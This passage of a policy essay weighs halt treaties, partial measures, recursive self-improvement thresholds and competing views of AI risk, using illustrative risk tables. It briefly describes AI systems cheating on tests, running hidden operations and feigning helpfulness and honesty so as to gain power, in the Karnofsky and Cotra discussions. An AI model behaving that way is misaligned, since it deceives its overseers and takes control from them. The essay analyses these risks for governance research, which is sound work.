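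Governments that disagree about AI could still sign such a treaty. A government that fears superintelligence gets a promise that the others will stop in time, while one that thinks those fears are exaggerated expects never to have to stop. Companies could also keep developing useful systems until the auditors found a serious problem.

But the treaty is a joint package, which works only if the institutes notice the danger in time, governments believe them, and every relevant developer stops. If each of these has an independent 80% chance of happening, the treaty has about a 51% chance of working. At OpenAI, people noticed a problem in May and again in June, and nobody stopped the test. Stopping the world's most valuable industry would face far more resistance than stopping one company's evaluation.

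Wording the trigger to put the burden of proof on developers could help. If the institutes must prove that a model is dangerous before development stops, development continues whenever the evidence is unclear. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, the activity stops unless staff can show that the alarm is false. A treaty could similarly require a pause after certain warning signs until the developer produced good evidence of safety. This would cause more unnecessary pauses, so sceptical governments would be less willing to sign.

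Parties can also weaken conditional promises as the condition comes closer to being met, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. A treaty would be harder to abandon than a company policy, though governments could still reinterpret the condition when complying became burdensome.

A late trigger leaves little time to organise a halt. If Cotra is right, agents could go from cheating on tests to running a hidden operation within about six months. Governments could not find the world's chips, train inspectors and agree on procedures in that time. A conditional treaty therefore works much better if governments build the chip register and inspection system while everyone is still allowed to train models.

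### When one part makes matters worse

Adopting only one part of a sufficient package can increase the risk. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general result of this kind in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). If an economy cannot meet one of the conditions it needs to work best, meeting as many of the others as possible is not always the best remaining choice.

Suppose a monopoly's factories pollute a river. Breaking up the monopoly would normally benefit customers by lowering the price, but a lower price also means more sales and more pollution. If the government can't control the pollution, the harm could outweigh the benefit. The best policy would both break up the monopoly and control the pollution, but breaking up the monopoly alone may be a mistake.

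A halt can have the same problem. Suppose a careful country leads in AI and a less careful rival follows, with these risks of catastrophe:

| | Rival continues | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| Careful country continues | 25% | 15% |
| Careful country stops | 45% | 5% |

The best outcome is for both countries to stop. If the careful country stops alone, the risk rises from 25% to 45%, because the rival then builds superintelligence first. If the rival has already stopped, the careful country lowers the risk from 15% to 5% by stopping too. The two countries could avoid the 45% risk by stopping on the same day.

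Some people would reject the numbers in this table because they think a superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, however cautious its builder. On that view, the risk might be 95% if anyone continues, so the careful country would lose little safety by stopping first. It might even gain a few months, because its rival would have to catch up. Two people can agree that a joint halt is the best policy and still disagree about whether one country should stop alone.

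A limit on training can also backfire if governments adopt it without restricting research. Suppose the limit holds for three years and then collapses, while researchers keep finding better methods and the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. Even with no more chips than before, developers could then jump to a system that would have taken 27 times as much compute as the last one anyone studied if they had trained it with the old methods. Without the limit, they would have reached that level in smaller steps and might have noticed problems on the way.

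Lipsey and Lancaster's result implies that a measure's place in the best package is not enough to justify adopting it alone. It doesn't imply that partial measures usually do harm. It is safer to ask whether a measure would reduce the risk even if the rest of the package were never adopted. Whistleblower protection probably would, since it makes dangers easier to discover under almost any set of rules. A halt by one careful country would reduce the risk only if it matters little who builds superintelligence, or if the country's example persuades the others to stop.

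## What each answer assumes about AI development

One commenter in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, who thought robust alignment was impossible, said the answer to Yudkowsky's question depended on how hard AGI is to build. If AGI needs training runs several orders of magnitude larger than today's, the commenter thought the minimum sufficient policy was a permanent global halt. But if someone could turn an existing model into AGI with a training run costing less than $50 million and ideas that fit in a few papers, the commenter thought perhaps no policy would be sufficient.

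At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, $50 million buys about 1,600 H100 chips, 100 times the largest cluster their draft agreement would leave unmonitored. Those 1,600 chips would reach the agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a week. Inspectors would have some chance of finding a cluster that size, but they couldn't confiscate an idea that fits in a few papers. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then after about four years the same work could be done with 16 chips, which would cost $500,000 and fall within the unmonitored limit.

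Compute is one of six assumptions that largely determine which policy a person will call sufficient:

| Assumption | One answer, and the policy it favours | The opposite answer, and the policy it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Time from human-level AI to superintelligence | Short: stop before human-level AI | Long: prepare now and stop if trouble appears |
| Compute needed | A lot: control large clusters | Little: restrict research as well, or rely on defences |
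| Difficulty of alignment | Hard: halt until somebody solves it | Easy: make every developer use the solution |
| Number of actors who could build it | Few: an agreement among them | Many: worldwide control of chips, or defences |
| Defences | Fall behind: keep dangerous models from existing | Keep up: pay for defences and spread them widely |
| Early failures | Give no warning: act in advance | Give warning: agree on a trigger |

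### Whether AI research can accelerate itself

A government that expects years to pass between human-level AI and superintelligence can wait to see how the first systems behave. If it expects a few months, it has to act earlier, because nobody could negotiate and enforce a treaty in that time.

The gap could be short if AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how strong this feedback would have to be. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps getting faster even when the numbers of researchers and chips stay the same. In their simplest version, this happens if

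return to research × research effort gained per point of capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability by combining the results of many tests into one score. The return to research is the rate at which algorithms improve divided by the rate at which research effort grows. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The last term is about 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The condition therefore holds if each point adds at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

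Their rough estimate of the real figure is a 9% productivity gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

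At 9%, the feedback fades. A 10% improvement in algorithms would raise research effort by about 6% (10% × 6.5 × 0.09), which would improve algorithms by about another 6%, then by 3.4%, and so on. At 16%, each improvement would be slightly larger than the one before.

The estimate is evidence that self-sustaining acceleration has not begun, but its inputs are too uncertain for it to be conclusive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% a point over the same range. But a newer estimate in Cunningham and colleagues' review, which counts the whole training process, is that algorithms improve tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and 9% would exceed it. Research effort may also be growing faster than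 before, however. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

An average can also hide a recent change. Suppose engineers became 1.5 times as productive over the first ten points and four times as productive by the sixteenth. The average would still be 9% per point, but each of the last six points would have added about 18%. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and their model does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

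This threshold affects what a halt has to include. Below it, a government could slow progress a good deal by freezing the supply of chips, because AI's contribution to research can't make up for the lost growth in compute. Above it, progress would keep accelerating on existing chips, so the government would also have to stop AI systems from doing AI research.

Even then, the acceleration might not last. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute. If AI cuts the compute for one to almost nothing but can't improve the other, total compute falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI will probably help most with improvements that are easy to check. Researchers may also run short of data, or of chips for experiments.

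The acceleration could also be limited to the abilities that help with AI research, since only those have to improve for the feedback to continue. AI could then advance quickly in programming and mathematics while most of the economy changed slowly. A government that waited for unusual economic growth might therefore act too late.

### Evidence on the other assumptions

In the studies that Cunningham and colleagues review, estimates of how fast compute requirements fall range from 1.5-fold a year for the first stage of training small models to tenfold a year for the whole process. In the earlier example, a ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP began when the largest runs were 500 times that limit. Developers could match those runs within the limit after 15 years at the slow rate, or less than three years at the fast one.

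One study in the review found that algorithms improved faster at large computing scales than at small ones. This would help a halt, since the most improved algorithms would be those that need the most compute. In an extreme case, a better algorithm would be useless to anyone without enough chips. But researchers may have found methods that suit huge clusters because they had huge clusters. If a treaty took these away, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work on small ones. The slow progress found at small scales is therefore an uncertain guide to the rate of progress during a halt.

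The purpose of a halt depends on how difficult alignment is. If alignment is impossible, only a permanent halt is sufficient. If it is merely hard, a temporary halt could give researchers time to solve it. If a solution exists but slows models down, governments need only make every developer use it. If the solution has no drawbacks, companies might adopt it without being required to. The Hugging Face incident in July 2026 is little evidence for any one of these cases over the others. OpenAI could study the failure afterwards and improve its safeguards, but nobody knows whether people could do the same with a system much more capable than they are.

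Even if alignment were easy to solve, misuse would remain a problem. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of a criminal who asks a model for a persuasive email. The model has no information showing whether the email is for marketing or for stealing passwords, so the best protections are outside the model, such as email filters and web browsers.

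The number of companies and states that could build advanced AI determines whether an agreement among a few of them is enough. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Kapoor and Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) says that models anyone can download trail the best ones by months and that rival states can catch up about as quickly. If so, a policy that binds only the leading companies gains very little time. But followers can currently buy or smuggle chips and copy what the leaders do, so these short gaps don't show how quickly anyone could catch up under a treaty that controlled the chips.

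Kapoor and Narayanan are more hopeful about defence. For years, programmers have used freely available tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Attackers could use them too, but defenders gained more because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes were painful, with teenagers taking down major websites, and that AI could upset the balance again. They think schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

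Scher and colleagues think defence has to succeed against too many technologies. If AI made ten dangerous technologies possible, and defenders had an independent 90% chance of keeping up with each, they would have only a 35% chance of keeping up with all ten. These figures are made up, but they show how someone can be optimistic about cybersecurity and still doubt that defence is sufficient. Cybersecurity is also unusually favourable to defenders, because companies can release a software patch within hours, while a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute.

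The last assumption is that a dangerous system would give warning signs. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such a system would fail long before anyone gave it real power. For example, if a shop robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them as quickly as possible, the owner would switch it off. They accept that an AI might pretend to be safe, but see this as an engineering problem that other AI systems can help solve.

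Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, is less sure. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), he says the best strategy for an AI that wanted power might be to always be helpful and honest, because people would then gradually put it in charge of more and more.

The Hugging Face incident shows that there are at least some warnings, which is a point in favour of treaties with a trigger, but a more deceptive system might give no warning.

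### Three views of the future

MIRI is pessimistic about alignment, defence and warning, but it makes one hopeful assumption, that building advanced AI still takes thousands of specialised chips. Without that assumption, it would face the same problem as the commenter who feared a $50 million training run. Scher and colleagues cite forecasters whose median dates for automating AI research fall between 2028 and 2033. They think AI systems might then produce something far beyond human ability within months or a few years, so they want the halt to begin before anyone builds an AI that can do this research.

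In 2023, Karnofsky thought the world needed a playbook more than a plan. A plan suits a project like starting a company, which will almost certainly fail unless people achieve several difficult things. By contrast, he thought the world had a reasonable chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if safety research hardly grew. A playbook is a set of "plays" that each improve the odds even if the others go badly. His plays were alignment research, safety standards, a successful but careful AI company, and better information security.

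He gave the example of a loose, voluntary standard. Companies would promise that before releasing a model that could copy itself and survive on the internet, they would publicly explain why they thought it was aligned and have outsiders test its security. Some companies would evade the rule, but those that refused to sign might lose staff and customers, and a government could later turn the standard into law.

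Karnofsky hoped that most of the plays would be redundant in the sense used earlier, so that a big enough success with one could compensate for failures elsewhere. This is plausible for alignment research if it produces a method so cheap that everybody uses it. It is less plausible for security, as he said himself. Protecting a model from theft does little good if its owner can't control it.

Experience with voluntary standards has been mixed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Karnofsky led the revision in which Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause. One of the company's reasons was that the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had reached a dangerous level, because admitting it could force a pause. In his own post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky said he expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. thezvi, in *Anthropic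 Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says Karnofsky now considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. A standard that companies can relax under pressure may still improve their habits, but it gives little protection when competition is strongest.

In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 50% even if humanity stayed reckless. He rated humanity's handling of AI close to 0 on a scale from 0 to 10. He saw no way to reach a low risk without government policy, because high confidence in safety requires everyone to follow the same rules. He therefore offers his playbook as advice about what is worth doing now and doesn't claim that it is sufficient.

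Karnofsky shares several of MIRI's worries, including that AI might go from roughly human level to far beyond it within months. But he thinks even a few months with human-level AI could provide "millions of person-years" of work on safety. They mainly disagree about whether AI systems at that stage would do this work honestly and well. MIRI considers that too unlikely to rely on, while Karnofsky thinks fairly simple measures might be enough to get them to do so.

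He also doubts that the race is a coordination problem in which everybody would slow down if the others did. Some developers don't believe in the risks, and some may accept them. If everyone who shared his concerns left the industry, he expects progress would slow only slightly. This is his case for working at a careful company. He has a large financial stake in one, Anthropic, because his wife is its president and one of its founders. The same reasoning also supports binding rules, since people who want to race won't stop voluntarily.

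Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did, and people to keep control of important decisions. They worry less about an AI takeover than about people using AI for crime, surveillance or exploitation. They recommend resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, and oppose nonproliferation, their term for any attempt to limit who can have powerful AI.

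They object to nonproliferation mainly because it is brittle. If a government relies on controlling chips, one discovery that makes training much cheaper could defeat the policy after society has neglected its other defences. They don't think AI has a physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium that nuclear controls relied on. Also, if everyone depends on a few approved models, a flaw in one affects everyone.

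They recognise that the two sides' policies can conflict. Releasing models openly spreads power and helps defenders, but it would be dangerous if AI were about to become superintelligent. A halt might contain a superintelligence but would concentrate power. They therefore doubt that a compromise would work, and suggest starting with measures that help under either view, such as whistleblower protection, incident reporting and early warning systems.

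Chips are a stronger bottleneck than Narayanan and Kapoor allow, at least for now, because so few companies can make them. But they are right that this bottleneck could weaken quickly, and Scher and colleagues would restrict research for the same reason. Resilience is also difficult in practice, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in 2026. It requires many agencies, companies and local bodies to do their part, and the American government has done little so far. Resilience is no simpler than a halt in the number of implementers it needs, though partial resilience would still do some good.

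### Whether the question is "downstream"

1a3orn objects that a person's choice of policy depends on their model of AI development, which means that their answer may also reveal that model. The commenter who compared the question to fixing a door thought it was meant to move people towards a mechanistic model of the problem. The commenter with the $50 million example reasoned from such a model, so a reader can see which assumptions led to the proposed halt and what would make the commenter give up on it.

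However, the policy alone would have revealed much less. Scher and colleagues point out that people may support a halt even if they aren't worried about misalignment, because it would also reduce the risks of war and mass unemployment. On the other side, *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI "deeply wrong" but says their policy conclusions may be correct, because an abnormally powerful technology makes it even more important not to slow down defences while adversaries improve their attacks.

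People who support a halt for different reasons may agree enough to sign a treaty but later disagree about when to lift the restrictions. Suppose three supporters fear misalignment, unemployment and war respectively. If researchers solve alignment, the first will want to end the halt, but the other two may not.

Asking what would change a person's answer can reveal hidden differences in assumptions. A participant in the thread suggested this question for p(doom), and it works at least as well for policies. Someone who would drop a halt if alignment were solved has a different model of AI development from someone who would drop it if small clusters became enough to build advanced AI. The question should also allow for people who don't want stricter AI policy. Another participant noted that someone who thinks AI poses little risk, or worries more about other threats, might prefer to do nothing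 or even to speed AI up.

1a3orn is right that people have to settle the disagreement by addressing the assumptions behind it. The writer who gave the $50 million example made a similar point about persuasion. People who think AGI is far away would have to believe that it could arrive within 10 to 20 years. Those attracted by its benefits would have to believe that humans might lose control of it. Those who hope to control several superintelligences would have to believe both that alignment is extremely hard and that a halt is practical. Repeating that a halt is necessary would not persuade any of these groups.

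### Choosing without knowing which model is right

Governments have to act before they know which assumptions are true. Suppose there are three models of AI development. In model 1, alignment is very hard and progress is sudden. In model 2, careful work has a good chance of preventing disaster. In model 3, AI develops much like earlier technologies. The risks of catastrophe, all made up, are:

| Policy | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
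|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 80% | 20% | 2% |
| Layered regulation | 70% | 5% | 1% |
| Halt | 10% | 8% | 5% |

In model 3, the halt increases the risk because it concentrates power and could lead to a war over enforcement, while the danger it prevents was already small.

If people accept a risk of 5%, the minimum sufficient policy depends entirely on which model they believe. Someone certain of model 3 would conclude that no policy is needed, someone certain of model 2 that layered regulation is needed, and someone certain of model 1 that no policy is sufficient.

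Most people are not certain, so they might weight each risk by how likely they think each model is. Suppose one adviser gives the models probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. For the halt, the overall risk is 0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.3 × 5, or 7.7%. A second adviser gives them 5%, 35% and 60%. Their totals are:

| Policy | First adviser | Second adviser |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 32.6% | 12.2% |
| Layered regulation | 23.3% | 5.9% |
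| Halt | 7.7% | 6.3% |

The first adviser should prefer the halt and the second regulation, even though they agree on every risk in the first table. Neither policy lowers the total to 5% for either adviser.

The second adviser's preference is also sensitive to the small probability she gives model 1, the worst of the three. If she raised that probability from 5% to 6% and kept the other two in proportion, she would prefer the halt. Compared with regulation, the halt reduces the risk by 60 percentage points in model 1 and increases it by only 3 or 4 points in the others.

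Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this calculation. They argue that probabilities for AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise theory to derive them from. An adviser whose choice depends on the difference between 5% and 6% should take this objection seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer a policy that at least does no harm if its main assumptions are wrong. Regulation passes this test because it lowers the risk in all three models, while the halt fails in model 3. But regulation still leaves a 70% risk in model 1, so a policy can pass this test and still be badly insufficient if model 1 is correct.

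Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal, and the example supports them. If the advisers could find out which model was true before choosing, they would pick the halt in model 1 and regulation in the other two. The first adviser's total risk would fall from 7.7% to 5.3%, and the second's from 5.9% to 2.9%. For the second adviser, finding out before choosing is sufficient, even though neither fixed policy is.

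That strategy works only if the evidence arrives before the catastrophe and while governments can still impose a halt. AI companies could provide some of that evidence by publishing figures that Cunningham and colleagues list, such as how much of their research budget goes to running AI systems and what share of technical advances those systems produce. Companies could report these figures without revealing how their models work, and governments would learn sooner whether AI research had begun to accelerate itself.
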